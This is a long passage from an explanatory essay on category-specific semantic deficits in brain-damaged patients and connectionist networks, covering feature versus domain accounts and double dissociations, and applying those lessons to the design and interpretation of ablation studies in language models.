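Durrant-Peatfield, Tyler and colleagues (1997), in *The distinctiveness of form and function in category structure*, tested the account in 300 small networks, each trained on 16 invented things. The researchers cut connections at random, regardless of feature type. The networks identified living things less accurately than artefacts until about half the connections were gone. After more than 60 per cent were gone, they identified artefacts less accurately.

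Durrant-Peatfield and colleagues compared this with R.C., another survivor of herpes encephalitis. R.C. could sort pictures of living things into their categories but had considerable trouble telling fierce animals from others. He was slightly impaired at sorting artefacts by category. But when he had to sort by a specific property, such as whether an appliance was electrical, he did significantly better with artefacts than with animals. This fits the idea that he still knew the features animals share but had lost knowledge of the ones that distinguish them.

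Greer, van Casteren and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Semantic Categories from Distributed Featural Representations*, trained a larger network on 48 invented animals and 48 invented objects. Each animal had 15 features that it shared with many other animals and 3 distinguishing features that did not support one another. Each object had fewer shared features, and its distinguishing features came in groups of three that always occurred together. As connections were removed, the network again did worse with animals at first, and it did slightly worse with objects only after 90 per cent of the connections were gone. By then the network had lost the distinguishing features of both categories, and the surviving shared features gave it a better chance of guessing the right animal than the right object.

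The network's errors also differed between categories. At first it mistook animals only for other animals of the same kind, while its errors with objects were more widely spread. Greer and colleagues note a similar tendency in A.A., a patient with progressive aphasia. Over two years, A.A. occasionally confused objects with things from quite different categories, but did so with living things only in the last test.

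However, the researchers built a much larger difference into the network than they found in volunteers' lists of the properties of real things. In those lists, 20 per cent of the correlated pairs for artefacts joined two distinctive features, compared with 11.7 per cent for living things. For the network's invented items, the figures were 35.7 and 2.6 per cent. The network shows that such a difference can produce an early deficit for animals, but not that the real difference is large enough to do so.

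The result also depended on scoring. Greer and colleagues first counted the known item closest to the network's output as its answer, so the network could never answer "don't know", although patients often do. They then tried rejecting any output that was too far from every known item. With a moderate limit, the network still lost animals first and objects later, but with a stricter limit it seemed worse at objects throughout. A damaged system that seems to have lost animals in a multiple-choice test might therefore seem to have lost objects if it could decline to answer.

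### What the Alzheimer's patients showed

On Devlin and Gonnerman's account, patients with mild Alzheimer's disease should do worse with artefacts, and those with severe disease should do worse with living things. Tyler and Moss's account predicts the reverse.

The first results supported Devlin and Gonnerman's account. Gonnerman and colleagues reported that patients with milder naming problems had deficits for artefacts, while those with more severe problems had deficits for living things. But Garrard and colleagues (1998) and Zannino and colleagues (2002) tested larger samples and did not find this association. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of pictures, because Laws and colleagues found that changing the pictures reversed the deficits.

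Aronoff and colleagues looked for less direct evidence by asking 15 patients with Alzheimer's disease to name pictures, then to arrange words from the same categories on a board with similar things close together. The patients placed the words closer together than healthy older people did, as though they no longer saw much difference between one insect and another. They did not place coloured chips closer together, so they seem to have understood the task.

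The researchers expected naming and arrangement to fail together mainly for living things at a late stage, when whole groups of features had been lost. In the categories of living things that patients named worst, more naming errors went with closer spacing (correlation −0.64). For badly named artefacts, the correlation was −0.36 and not significant. With so few patients, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. The study also tested each patient at only one stage of the disease, so it could not show which category that patient had lost first.

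The evidence for Tyler and Moss's order is also weak. Greer and colleagues cite patients with semantic dementia who first had trouble with living things, but only one of the 30 properly tested patients mentioned earlier did worse with living things at all. The most direct test of either order would be to follow the same people for several years, using items that healthy people find equally hard.

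It would also help to measure the assumed features more carefully, because small differences in them can reverse the prediction, as they reversed the effect of cutting connections in the hub-and-spoke network. A researcher who knows only that features are correlated cannot predict which category will fail first.

### The label on the test set

In an ablation study, a component may carry information that doesn't correspond to the researcher's label for the test set. Suppose a component of a language model carries information about what things look like. A researcher ablates it and asks the model about animals and tools. Accuracy falls sharply on animals, because the model relies more on appearance when it answers about them, and the researcher concludes that the component stores knowledge of animals. This conclusion comes partly from the test design, because a researcher who compares only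 animals with tools can only classify the component as an animal component, a tool component or neither.

Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by testing more categories, as Warrington and Shallice did with J.B.R. If the component carries information about appearance, ablating it should also impair answers about precious stones and fabrics, whereas those answers should survive if it carries knowledge of living things. These categories are more informative than additional animals and tools, because both explanations predict the same result for animals and tools.

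Researchers should measure beforehand how much each category depends on appearance, for example by having people rate the categories or by counting features as Farah and McClelland did. They can then test whether this measure predicts the losses better than the division into living and nonliving does. Without such a measure, researchers can too easily explain an awkward result afterwards, as with musical instruments. Even a measure that predicts the losses well does not prove that the component carries information about appearance, since the categories may also differ in familiarity or in some other way that nobody measured.

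The correlated-feature accounts give another reason to compare an ablation with random ablations that do as much overall harm. In the networks of Tyler and Moss's group, random damage was enough to produce a category deficit, so the deficit was no evidence of where the damage was. The comparison should cover several levels of severity, because random damage may impair one category more when it is mild and the other more when it is severe.

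## Testing category accounts against feature accounts

J.B.R. lost knowledge of precious stones along with most living things, which suggests that the damage removed a kind of feature and affected whole categories only as a result. Other patients have lost knowledge of animals and very little else, which led some researchers to conclude that the brain keeps knowledge of animals separate. A patient who fails on animals and succeeds on tools is consistent with both explanations, so researchers had to find other results for which the two make different predictions.

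### A patient who lost only animals

Caramazza and Shelton (1998), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain*, proposed the domain-specific hypothesis. In their version, one evolved system deals with animate things and another with inanimate things, each with its own neural mechanisms. Recognising a predator or a source of food quickly would have helped our ancestors survive. The hypothesis therefore allows only a few domains, which a later version lists as animals, plants, other people and tools. A patient who lost knowledge of kitchen items but of no other objects would count against the hypothesis.

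Their main evidence was a patient called E.W., who had severe trouble naming animals and recognising them by sight or sound, but did normally with fruit, vegetables and man-made objects. E.W. also answered questions about what things look like, such as whether a whale has legs, and about other facts, such as whether dogs are domestic animals (examples from Mahon and Caramazza, 2009, *Concepts and Categories*). E.W. did badly on both kinds of question about animals and well on both kinds about everything else. A patient who had lost only knowledge of appearance should still know that dogs are domestic, and should also have trouble with the appearance of objects.

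E.W. also had difficulty judging whether pictures showed real or invented animals, so part of the problem may have been in recognising shapes. But K.C., who had a similar deficit, was relatively good at telling real animals from invented ones, so this kind of loss can occur without trouble recognising shapes.

### What the sensory/functional theory predicts

Mahon and Caramazza drew three predictions from Farah and McClelland's network, the best-developed version of the sensory/functional theory.

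1. No deficit should be narrower than living or nonliving things.
2. Patients who do worse with living things should have lost more visual knowledge than functional knowledge.
3. Patients who have lost more visual knowledge than functional knowledge should do worse with living things.

The cases of E.W. and M.D. contradict the prediction about narrow deficits. M.D. had trouble with fruit and vegetables but not with animals. If both categories depended on one store of visual knowledge, damage to that store should have impaired both. Supporters of feature theories responded by dividing knowledge more finely. Warrington and McCarthy had already suggested in 1987 that colour matters more for fruit and vegetables than for animals. In 2003 Cree and McRae sorted the features that healthy people listed for things into nine kinds, including colour, movement, taste and function. Fruit and vegetables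 scored highest on colour and taste, animals high on movement, and nonliving things high on function. With nine kinds of feature, a theory can in principle account for a separate deficit in each of the three groups.

Mahon and Caramazza objected that the features that separate animals from tools may not separate a horse from a donkey, which is the distinction patients usually fail to make. Some of the finer theory's own predictions have also failed. One patient with a deficit for fruit and vegetables had no special difficulty with colours. Other patients had lost knowledge of the colours of things but did no worse with fruit and vegetables than with other categories.

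The evidence on the second prediction is mixed. Several patients besides E.W. have lost both visual and functional knowledge of living things. But Gainotti's *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization* (2015) lists others whose visual knowledge suffered more than their functional knowledge, including Michelangelo, the man who had been active in the World Wildlife Fund. Critics have questioned the methods of some of these studies.

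Farah and McClelland's network lost some functional knowledge after purely visual damage, so a similar loss in patients is not evidence against an interactive feature account, in which features support one another. Patients who have lost visual and functional knowledge equally are still a problem for the account, because the network lost less functional knowledge than visual knowledge. Stronger support between features might make the two losses more equal, but it would also make visual damage do more harm to knowledge of objects, which E.W. had kept.

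Lambon Ralph and colleagues described a patient in 1998 who contradicts the third prediction. This patient had lost more visual than functional knowledge but was, if anything, worse with nonliving things. This is probably the hardest of the three results for the theory to explain, because losing visual features should do the most harm to the things that have the most of them, whether or not features support one another. However, the comparison depends on the visual and functional questions being equally hard, which is difficult to arrange.

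It is also unclear what functional knowledge of a wild animal would be. In their dictionary count, Farah and McClelland classed a feature as functional only if it described what a thing does or is for. Caramazza and Shelton repeated the count but compared visual features with all non-sensory ones, and the difference between living and nonliving things was no longer significant. A basic assumption of the theory therefore depends on how functional knowledge is defined.

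### Seventy-nine cases

In 2003 Capitani, Laiacona, Mahon and Caramazza reviewed the published patients to find out which categories people lose and whether each loss goes with a particular kind of knowledge. They found 79 case studies with enough information, 61 describing a deficit for living things and 18 for man-made objects. They could confidently interpret the results of fewer than half of these cases. They concluded that patients can lose animals separately from fruit and vegetables, and that there was no reliable link between the category a patient had lost and the kind of knowledge affected.

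The evidence for the split between animals and plant foods is stronger than the evidence against a link. A few clear cases are enough to show that two categories can be impaired separately, but showing that two things are unrelated takes many patients and sensitive tests. The review had few patients with reliable data.

Evidence against the sensory/functional theory also does not necessarily support evolved domains. Borgo and Shallice had argued that people identify drinks, materials and edible substances by their sensory qualities, so patients who lose knowledge of living things should lose knowledge of these categories too. Laiacona, Capitani and Caramazza (2003), in *Category-specific semantic deficits do not reflect the sensory/functional organization of the brain*, reported a patient who had lost knowledge of living things but kept knowledge of the other three categories. They acknowledged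 that this result fits the domain-specific hypothesis and the correlated-feature account equally well.

### Things you can buy at the supermarket

J.P. was a 22-year-old student when he developed herpes encephalitis in 1995, and surgeons had to remove part of his left temporal lobe. The following year his family noticed that he had particular trouble naming things "that you can buy at the supermarket". Siri, Kensinger and colleagues tested him several times over the next six years and compared him with healthy male students (*Questioning the Living/Nonliving Dichotomy*, 2003).

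On one naming test, the patient named fruit, vegetables, birds, insects, musical instruments, toys and kitchen items poorly. He named other animals, body parts, tools, clothing, vehicles and furniture normally. His difficulty with fruit, vegetables and instruments remained when Siri and colleagues compared them with animals, furniture and vehicles of similar familiarity and visual complexity. He could still say which category every picture belonged to.

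The test had only eight pictures per category, and healthy people scored near the maximum, so the researchers gave him a harder one. He again did very badly with fruit, vegetables, birds and instruments, and also with flowers. But this time he also fell below the healthy range on animals, vehicles, furniture, tools and clothing. The categories that had seemed intact were therefore impaired too, but less severely. His results with insects, kitchen items, tools and toys also varied between sessions.

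Siri and colleagues took his case as evidence that the brain organises knowledge by the properties of objects, which can cut across the division between living and nonliving things. The domain-specific hypothesis explains why he lost knowledge of fruit and vegetables but did better with animals. It does not explain why he also lost knowledge of birds, which are animals, or of musical instruments, for which a specialised system is unlikely to have evolved.

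J.P.'s case is weaker evidence than it may seem, because categories can fail together without sharing anything. A large injury may damage two separate systems that happen to be close together, and J.P. had lost much of a temporal lobe. He had also lost his sense of smell and much of his sense of taste. When asked about fruit and vegetables, he said, "I can't taste food anymore, and I'm not interested in it." This lack of interest might have slowed his relearning of their names, but it would not explain his difficulty with birds or instruments.

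Many other patients have trouble with both living things and musical instruments, but researchers disagree about why. Capitani and colleagues attributed the pattern to poor matching for familiarity and similar variables. Gainotti replies that at least two studies found it despite careful matching. Mahon and Caramazza point out that some patients have lost knowledge of living things but kept knowledge of instruments. Gainotti argues that animals and instruments share only some of their features. People know both by sight and sound, but sight matters more for animals and sound for instruments, so whether a patient loses both depends on exactly where the damage is. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test because it allows either result.

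### Knowledge built from experience

In Gainotti's own account, the brain builds its knowledge of each category where the relevant sensory and motor information comes together. He relies on studies in which healthy people rated how much each sense, and their own actions, contributed to their knowledge of different things. They rated vision highest for every category, followed by the other senses for living things and by actions for man-made objects. The categories therefore differ mainly in what people combine with vision.

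This account also predicts where the brain damage behind each deficit should be, and the evidence broadly supports it. Panis, Torfs and colleagues (2017) summarise this evidence in *Neuropsychological evidence for the temporal dynamics of category-specific naming*. Patients who have lost knowledge of living things usually have damage to the front and underside of both temporal lobes, which receive information from sight, hearing, smell and taste. Patients who have lost knowledge of man-made objects usually have damage to left frontal and parietal areas, which deal with touch and movement. Knowledge of body parts tends to be lost along with knowledge of objects, and knowledge of food along with knowledge of living things. But a supporter of evolved domains could reply that these systems developed close to the senses they use, so the locations alone do not show which account is right.

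The strongest evidence for inborn organisation comes from blind people. Some studies suggest that their visual areas are divided by category even though they have never seen the things in question. Gainotti considers these findings still disputed, and concluded in 2015 that the evidence was not yet enough to choose between inborn and experience-based theories. Mahon and Caramazza had already moved some way towards a compromise in 2009, when they argued that domain and sensory modality jointly shape how the brain organises knowledge.

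Panis and colleagues tried to test the theories against each other by measuring how much of an object's outline people needed to recognise it. They showed fragments making up 10 per cent of the outline, then added more over up to ten showings until the person named the object or the outline was complete. The outlines of natural things resemble one another, so a rough guess from memory should help to join the fragments. Healthy people should therefore have an early advantage with natural things, and this advantage should shrink or disappear in someone who has lost the stored shapes. They tested G.A., who had trouble mainly with natural objects after herpes encephalitis. The results were consistent with the idea that a faulty exchange between early and late stages of vision can produce a category deficit. Such a fault may explain some failures with pictures, but it does not explain why E.W.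 had trouble with questions about whether dogs are domestic.

### Two categories and two kinds of question

When ablating some neurons harms a language model's answers about animals but not about tools, researchers face the same choice of explanations. The neurons may carry knowledge of animals or knowledge of how things look.

The questions E.W. was asked suggest a way to test the two accounts. The researcher writes separate questions about appearance and use for both categories, such as whether zebras have stripes, whether people keep cows for milk, whether a saw has teeth and whether people cut wood with it. The four sets should be about equally hard for the intact model. The table uses invented numbers to show the predicted fall in the right answer's lead over the wrong one after ablation.

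| Account | Animals, appearance | Animals, use | Tools, appearance | Tools, use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple feature | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Interactive feature | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The category account predicts a loss on both kinds of question about animals, and the simple feature account predicts a loss on appearance in both categories. The numbers for the interactive account come from assuming that

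fall in lead = *a* + *b* × (share of the thing's features that concern appearance).

Here *a* is the direct loss of the answer, which is 1 for questions about appearance and 0 for questions about use. The other term is the support that the missing features gave to the model's other information about the thing, with *b* set to 5. The invented animal from earlier had 12 visual features out of 15 and the tool had 6 out of 12, so their shares of visual features are 0.8 and 0.5.

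Counting only right answers can make the interactive account look exactly like the category account. If the right answer leads by 3.8 points on every question in the intact model, its lead after the ablation is −1.2 and −0.2 on the two kinds of question about animals, and 0.3 and 1.3 on the two kinds about tools. The model then gets every question about animals wrong and every question about tools right. Recording the lead distinguishes the two accounts by showing that it shrank on all four kinds of question.

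Under this formula, animals can lose at most 1.6 times as much support as tools (0.8 divided by 0.5), however strong the interaction is. A large loss on animals with no loss on tools would therefore count against the interactive account. Real networks may not follow such a simple formula, so it would help to add a category such as precious stones. If 80 per cent of the features of precious stones also concern appearance, the interactive account predicts the same losses as for animals, 5 and 4, while the category account predicts no loss.

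The test can also show that both labels are partly right. If the ablated neurons carry only the appearance of animals, removing them would cause a loss in just one of the four cells, animal appearance. To detect this, the researcher must check whether the gap between appearance and use is larger for animals than for tools. This comparison involves four averages instead of two, so it needs about twice as many questions in each cell for the same precision. Answering the extra questions would have been a serious burden for E.W., but they add little work when testing a model.

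### China and capital cities

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a similar crossed design in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, for the capital, currency and language of ten countries. When a model names the capital of China, some of its activity may represent China and some may represent the idea of a capital.

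Deng and colleagues analysed this activity with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list tends to respond to something fairly specific. They grouped positions from neighbouring layers if their values rose and fell together over the words of a prompt. They then discarded positions that responded to more than 1 per cent of ordinary text, and ablated the remaining groups one at a time.

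The intact model gave Beijing a probability of 97 per cent. After the researchers ablated the group for China, the model's most probable answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, which are all capitals but not China's. After they ablated the group for capitals, the top answers were "the", "China" and "Beijing", each with a probability of 12 per cent or less. Both ablations greatly reduced the probability of the right answer, so accuracy alone would hardly have distinguished them. The wrong answers distinguished them by showing what the model could still do, much as J.B.R.'s ability to say that something was an animal showed what he had kept.

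However, Deng and colleagues had chosen these groups partly because ablating them changed the answers in this way, so the wrong answers alone are weak evidence. In a better test, they used differently worded questions and amplified a second group while ablating the first. When they replaced China with Nigeria in this way and asked for China's language, the model answered "English". Across the questions about countries, they could switch the country 96 per cent of the time, the kind of fact 93 per cent, and both 90 per cent.

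The method worked much less well for changing verbs, for example into the past tense or a synonym. The rates were 48, 23 and 19 per cent, and ablating these groups also reduced accuracy on the questions about countries to 73 per cent. Countries and kinds of fact seem largely separable in this model, but some other pairs of labels a researcher might choose are not.

### Chief executives, companies and people's names

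Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, left more explanations open. They looked for neurons that represent a relation, such as "is the chief executive of", independently of any particular company or person. For each of 12 relations in two Llama-2 models, they selected the 3,000 neurons whose activity best distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about the others. They then set the activity of these neurons to zero and tested the models on 50 new facts for each relation.

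Accuracy fell for most relations, while disabling 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The new facts concerned different companies, people and other subjects from those used to select the neurons, so the researchers argued that the loss could only come from the relation. But facts about chief executives share more than the relation, since they all begin with a company and end with a person's name. The table shows how four kinds of fact could distinguish between these explanations.

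| What the neurons carry | Company's chief executive | Company's headquarters | Person's father | Person's birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relation | loss | no loss | no loss | no loss |
| Knowledge of companies | loss | loss | no loss | no loss |
| Help with producing people's names | loss | no loss | loss | no loss |

Liu and colleagues' results cover part of this table. Disabling the neurons for chief executives slightly improved answers about headquarters in both models, which counts against the idea that these neurons carry general knowledge of companies. The explanation based on people's names is harder to rule out, because the neurons selected for chief executives overlapped considerably with those selected for fathers.

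Some answers also recur. One of the relations links landmarks to continents, so 50 questions about continents must repeat the same few answers. Neurons that help the model output "Europe" would look like neurons for the relation. Liu and colleagues found that disabling only 50 neurons reduced accuracy on questions about which constellation a star belongs to from 80 to 50 per cent, and suggested that relations with fewer different answers may depend on fewer neurons. We would also expect this if some of the neurons helped to produce particular answers.

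The researchers also looked for neurons that respond to kinds of subject, such as companies, and most of these were different from the neurons for relations. The two labels are therefore less likely to describe the same thing. But each list was cut off at 3,000 neurons, and a neuron just below the cutoff for companies could still matter for questions about them. Ablating each set and measuring performance on all four kinds of fact would test this more directly.

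### Culture without language

A cut-off causes a similar problem in a study of culture. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) wanted to separate knowledge of a culture from knowledge of its language. They used Wikipedia to find language neurons, which were active mainly for one or a few of six languages. They used proverbs, survey answers, stories and other texts to find culture neurons, which were active mainly for one or a few of six cultures. In each case they kept the most selective 1 per cent. They then removed the language neurons from the culture neurons and called the remaining culture neurons, about 57 per cent, "pure".

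In one model, ablating these pure culture neurons impaired the prediction of cultural texts about 76 per cent as much as ablating all the culture neurons. Ablating random sets of the same size had almost no effect. But subtracting the language list from the culture list does not remove every neuron that responds to language. A neuron that just missed the top 1 per cent for Danish would still count as purely cultural if it made the list for Danish culture.

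Their main experiments measured the harm only on cultural texts, so they could not show whether the pure culture neurons also matter for ordinary Danish. A crossed test would use texts about Danish customs and texts about English customs, each in both languages. Neurons for Danish culture should matter for texts about Danish customs in either language, and neurons for the Danish language should matter for Danish-language texts about either set of customs.

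Namazifard and Galke also found no neurons that all six cultures shared, which they took as a sign that models represent each culture separately. But their method looked for neurons much more active for some cultures than for others, so it would almost inevitably miss any that served all cultures equally. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such general culture neurons in six models. Disabling them significantly lowered scores on tests of cultural knowledge but had only minor effects on general tests of language understanding. These neurons are therefore unlikely to simply support language, a possibility that a test on cultural texts alone could not have ruled out.

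## What a double dissociation shows

Crossed questions help show what a single lesion has removed. To find out whether two abilities depend on different parts of a system, researchers have more often looked for two lesions with opposite effects. Hillis and Caramazza (1991), in *Category-Specific Naming and Comprehension Impairment*, described one of the clearest pairs, J.J. and P.S., the patients from the debate over missing control groups. J.J. was a 67-year-old retired executive who had had a stroke. P.S. was a 45-year-old who ran a small contracting business and had suffered a severe blow to the head. Both had damage mainly in the left temporal lobe.

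Hillis and Caramazza tested the two men on the same 144 pictures, 46 of animals and 98 of other things, such as furniture, fruit and clothing. On the matching tests, a patient got credit for a word only if he accepted the right picture and rejected two wrong ones. The table shows the percentages each man got right six months after his brain damage.

| Test | J.J., animals | J.J., other things | P.S., animals | P.S., other things |
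|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming aloud | 91 | 20 | 39 | 82 |
| Writing the name | 70 | 15 | 35 | 71 |
| Matching spoken words to pictures | 91 | 60 | 93 | 99 |
| Matching written words to pictures | 98 | 43 | 89 | 84 |

P.S. also did badly with vegetables, naming only 3 of 12. Excluding them raises his score for naming other things aloud to 90 per cent.

Warrington and Shallice had already used opposite deficits to argue against explanations based on difficulty. The argument is stronger here because both men saw the same pictures. If animals were harder, J.J. should have had trouble with them too, so no fixed difference in difficulty can explain both results. The men's interests do not explain the results either, since J.J.'s hobbies were carpentry and mechanics, while P.S. hunted, watched documentaries about animals and visited wildlife reserves.

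Hillis and Caramazza concluded that the brain organises word meanings by category. They left open whether it stores each category in its own place or whether patients lose members of a category together because those members share features. J.J. was also relatively good with means of transport, and P.S. relatively poor, so Hillis and Caramazza wondered whether the two men differed in their knowledge of things that move.

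### One resource and two opposite patterns

Some double dissociations come from different amounts of damage to a single system. Shallice called this a resource artefact, where the resource is whatever the system needs for its tasks and loses through damage. Suppose tasks A and B use the same resource. The score on B equals the percentage of the resource that is left, so it falls steadily as damage increases. The score on A stays high under mild damage and then drops sharply.

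| Damage | Resource left (%) | Task A (%) | Task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mild | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Severe | 50 | 20 | 50 |

The mildly damaged case does better on A than on B, and the severely damaged case does better on B than on A. A researcher who compared the two tasks only within each case would find a double dissociation. But the severe case does worse than the mild case on both tasks, as we would expect if it had lost more of the same resource. Some theories of Alzheimer's disease predict this reversal, with the worse category changing as the damage spreads.

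As a safeguard, Shallice compares the two cases on each task. One case must do significantly better on task A, and the other significantly better on task B. A single resource cannot produce this cross-over if having more of it never lowers a score, because whichever case had more of the resource left would do at least as well as the other on both tasks.

J.J. and P.S. clearly meet this condition when they name pictures aloud or in writing, but not when they match spoken words to pictures, because P.S. did about as well as J.J. with animals and far better with everything else. Based on the matching test alone, J.J. might just have had more damage to the same system, though P.S. scored so high that the test may have missed a mild deficit.

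The better evidence for opposite comprehension deficits comes from definitions that Hillis and Caramazza collected 13 months after the brain damage. J.J. defined every animal correctly but was clearly wrong about 15 per cent of the other words. P.S. was wrong about 16 per cent of animals and vegetables but made no errors on a matched list of other words. J.J. described a heron as a tall bird with a long neck that lives near water, while P.S. called it "a fish". P.S. knew that an apricot is like a small peach, while J.J. could remember only that it is a fruit.

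Davies points out that even two classical dissociations may fail to meet Shallice's condition. Suppose normal scores on both tasks start at 80. One patient scores 95 on A and 79 on B, and another scores 40 on A and 81 on B. Each patient is normal on one task and impaired on the other. But the two-point difference on B could easily be due to chance, so the second patient may just have more damage to a shared resource.

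### Explanations that survive the safeguard

Shallice's argument assumes that losing part of a resource never improves a score. This assumption can fail in a network, as in the earlier example where zero and mean ablation of one neuron had opposite effects. Each damaged model scored higher than the other on one category, although the two ablations differed only in which answer they biased the model towards.

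Bullinaria notes in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that Dunn and Kirsner showed in 1988 that a double dissociation does not generally justify inferring separate modules. Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter criterion called reversed association, in which two scores change in the same direction in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. Suppose an intact model scores 95 on both tasks, one ablation leaves 80 on A and 30 on B, and another leaves 30 on A and 80 on B. Each ablation lowers both scores, but from the first ablated model to the second, the score on A falls and the score on B rises. A single quantity cannot produce this pattern if each score either always rises or always falls as that quantity grows.

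A double dissociation can occur even if both tasks use the same two resources. Suppose tasks A and B both need parts M1 and M2, but A depends more on M1 and B depends more on M2. Partial damage to M1 then mainly impairs A, and partial damage to M2 mainly impairs B. In the earlier example of visual and functional features, this difference in dependence produced opposite deficits for animals and tools, even though neither category had its own store. Shallice also noted that patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field form a double dissociation, although the visual cortex has no separate module for each position.

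In McClelland and Lupyan's *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, two kinds of impairment had opposite effects on one network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. With 80 per cent of its connections removed before training, the network got 75 per cent of regular verbs and 22 per cent of exceptions right. Another version kept its connections, but the regular ending was missing 60 per cent of the time during training, as it might be for a child with a perceptual difficulty. It got 38 per cent of regular verbs and 97 per cent of exceptions right.

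Each impaired version of the network does better than the other on one kind of verb, so the pair passes Shallice's test. The same network learned both kinds perfectly without either impairment. McClelland and Lupyan acknowledge that a real perceptual difficulty would also affect exceptions, so the contrast would be less extreme. Both impairments were present from the start of training, so the result is less relevant to adult patients and to ablations of a trained model.

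### Plaut's reading network

In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged a network trained to read and produced opposite deficits in reading concrete and abstract words. The deficits resembled those of two patients. P.W. read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones, while C.A.V. read 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones.

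The network came from *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993), a study of a disorder in which patients make errors such as reading "river" as "ocean". The network learned 40 words. A direct pathway ran from letter units through ten hidden units to 98 units for features of meaning, and produced a rough version of the word's meaning there. A loop through ten "clean-up" units then adjusted that version until it matched the exact meaning. Concrete words had more features than abstract ones, and their features occurred together more often, so the loop could do more to restore them. Abstract words depended more on the direct pathway getting their features right.

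Plaut damaged the two pathways separately. Removing 20 per cent of the connections from the letter units to the hidden units severely impaired the network's performance on abstract words and had less effect on concrete ones. Removing 70 per cent of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired performance on concrete words more. Every connection helped to process both kinds of word, so no part of the network was reserved for either.

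The effects of individual lesions were less predictable. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, emphasise that random damage to either pathway in Plaut's network could produce either deficit, even though damage to each pathway usually produced only one. Two patients with opposite deficits might therefore have damage to the same pathway. A researcher who studied only these two patients could not safely infer that concrete and abstract words depend on different pathways, or even that they depend on the same pathways to different degrees.

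Malharin and colleagues tried to reproduce this in a simpler network with no hidden units, only connections from letters to meanings and connections among the meaning units. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of one set of connections at a time. When they damaged the connections from letters, most copies did worse with abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse with concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units caused deficits only for concrete words. The simpler network therefore reproduced Plaut's finding for one site but not the other.

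These reversals are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the researchers counted any difference between the two kinds of word, however small. Their measure of error, the distance between the network's output and the correct pattern of features, may also exaggerate the deficits for concrete words. If a network produced no features, its distance would be 4 from a word with 16 features but only 2 from a word with 4, even though it had lost both meanings completely.

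### Small networks and large ones

Bullinaria and Chater's conclusion, also published in 1995, seemed to contradict Plaut's. They trained networks on regular items, which follow a common rule, and irregular ones, which do not. They then removed units or connections, shrank the weights, or added noise to the weights. Small networks showed dissociations in both directions, but in larger networks the double dissociations disappeared and only the irregular items were especially vulnerable.

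Bullinaria attributes this to regular items supporting one another during training. The network therefore learns them sooner, and its output units for them end up further from the point where the answer would change. Gradual damage brings all the output units closer to that point, and those for irregular items usually reach it first.

In a small network, one connection can upset this order. Bullinaria measures the risk with the ratio

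*C* = input from one connection / total input to the output unit.

If *C* is greater than 1, removing that connection changes the sign of the total and can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Many connections had ratios well above 1 in a network with 30 hidden units, but very few did in one with 100. Bullinaria estimates that a reliable simulation may need tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the minimum needed to learn the task. Juola and Plunkett's network had 200 hidden units and still produced opposite pairs, but it also had to learn more than 3,000 words.

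On Bullinaria's account, Plaut's result is compatible with this. The two pathways contribute to concrete and abstract words to different degrees, and damage to each has its own typical effect. The disagreement is then mainly about whether to call the pathways modules, a word Bullinaria would prefer researchers to avoid.

This explains the typical deficits in Plaut's network, but not the opposite deficits that damage to the same pathway occasionally produces. Those may occur because the network is small. With only ten units in a hidden layer, a random lesion can easily remove a few connections that matter much more for one kind of word than for the other.

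Bullinaria later produced a full cross-over in a larger network by making irregular items about 30 times as frequent in training as regular ones. Frequency and regularity both protect an item from damage, but at different rates. Removing a few hidden units or connections mostly impaired the regular items, while removing many mostly impaired the irregular ones. With suitable amounts of two different kinds of damage, one damaged network did better on regular items and the other did better on irregular items.

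This needed a careful balance between frequency, regularity and damage. That may seem contrived, but irregular words in English do tend to be common, because rare ones tend to become regular or drop out of use. So the original claim that large distributed networks do not produce strong double dissociations holds only when the two sets of items do not differ in several such ways at once.

A language model has far more units than any of these networks, but it also has far more to learn, so its size alone does not guarantee that removing a few components will have only small, gradual effects.

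### A double dissociation as ordinary evidence

Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* includes food allergies among its everyday examples. One person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, but people do not have separate digestive systems for the two foods. The reactions differ only in some details of an otherwise identical process.

Another of Chater's examples involves backup strategies. People usually stand and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can no longer write properly. Someone with injured legs can write from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. Each injury impairs a different task, even though both tasks normally use the same hand and legs. Ablation results could be misleading in the same way if a network has backup components that can take over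 in one task but not in the other.

Chater thinks deficits can still be informative. Even a single dissociation can count strongly against a theory if no model of that kind can reproduce it. He rejects only a general rule for inferring separate systems from a double dissociation, and would judge each case on its merits. Davies largely agrees. He remarks that reaction times don't prove theories either, yet nobody writes papers complaining that they don't mean much. In his view, connectionist models have mainly added to the list of explanations that a researcher must compare.

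Research on reading aloud illustrates this comparison. Patient K.T. read regular words and invented ones perfectly but only 47 per cent of irregular words. W.B. read 90 per cent of real words but could not read even simple invented ones. According to one model, the brain has one route that looks up whole words and another that converts letters to sounds by rule. A rival connectionist model also has two routes, but one can handle every kind of word, while the other goes through meaning and helps only with real words. Either model can explain both patients' results, so researchers need other evidence to choose between the models.

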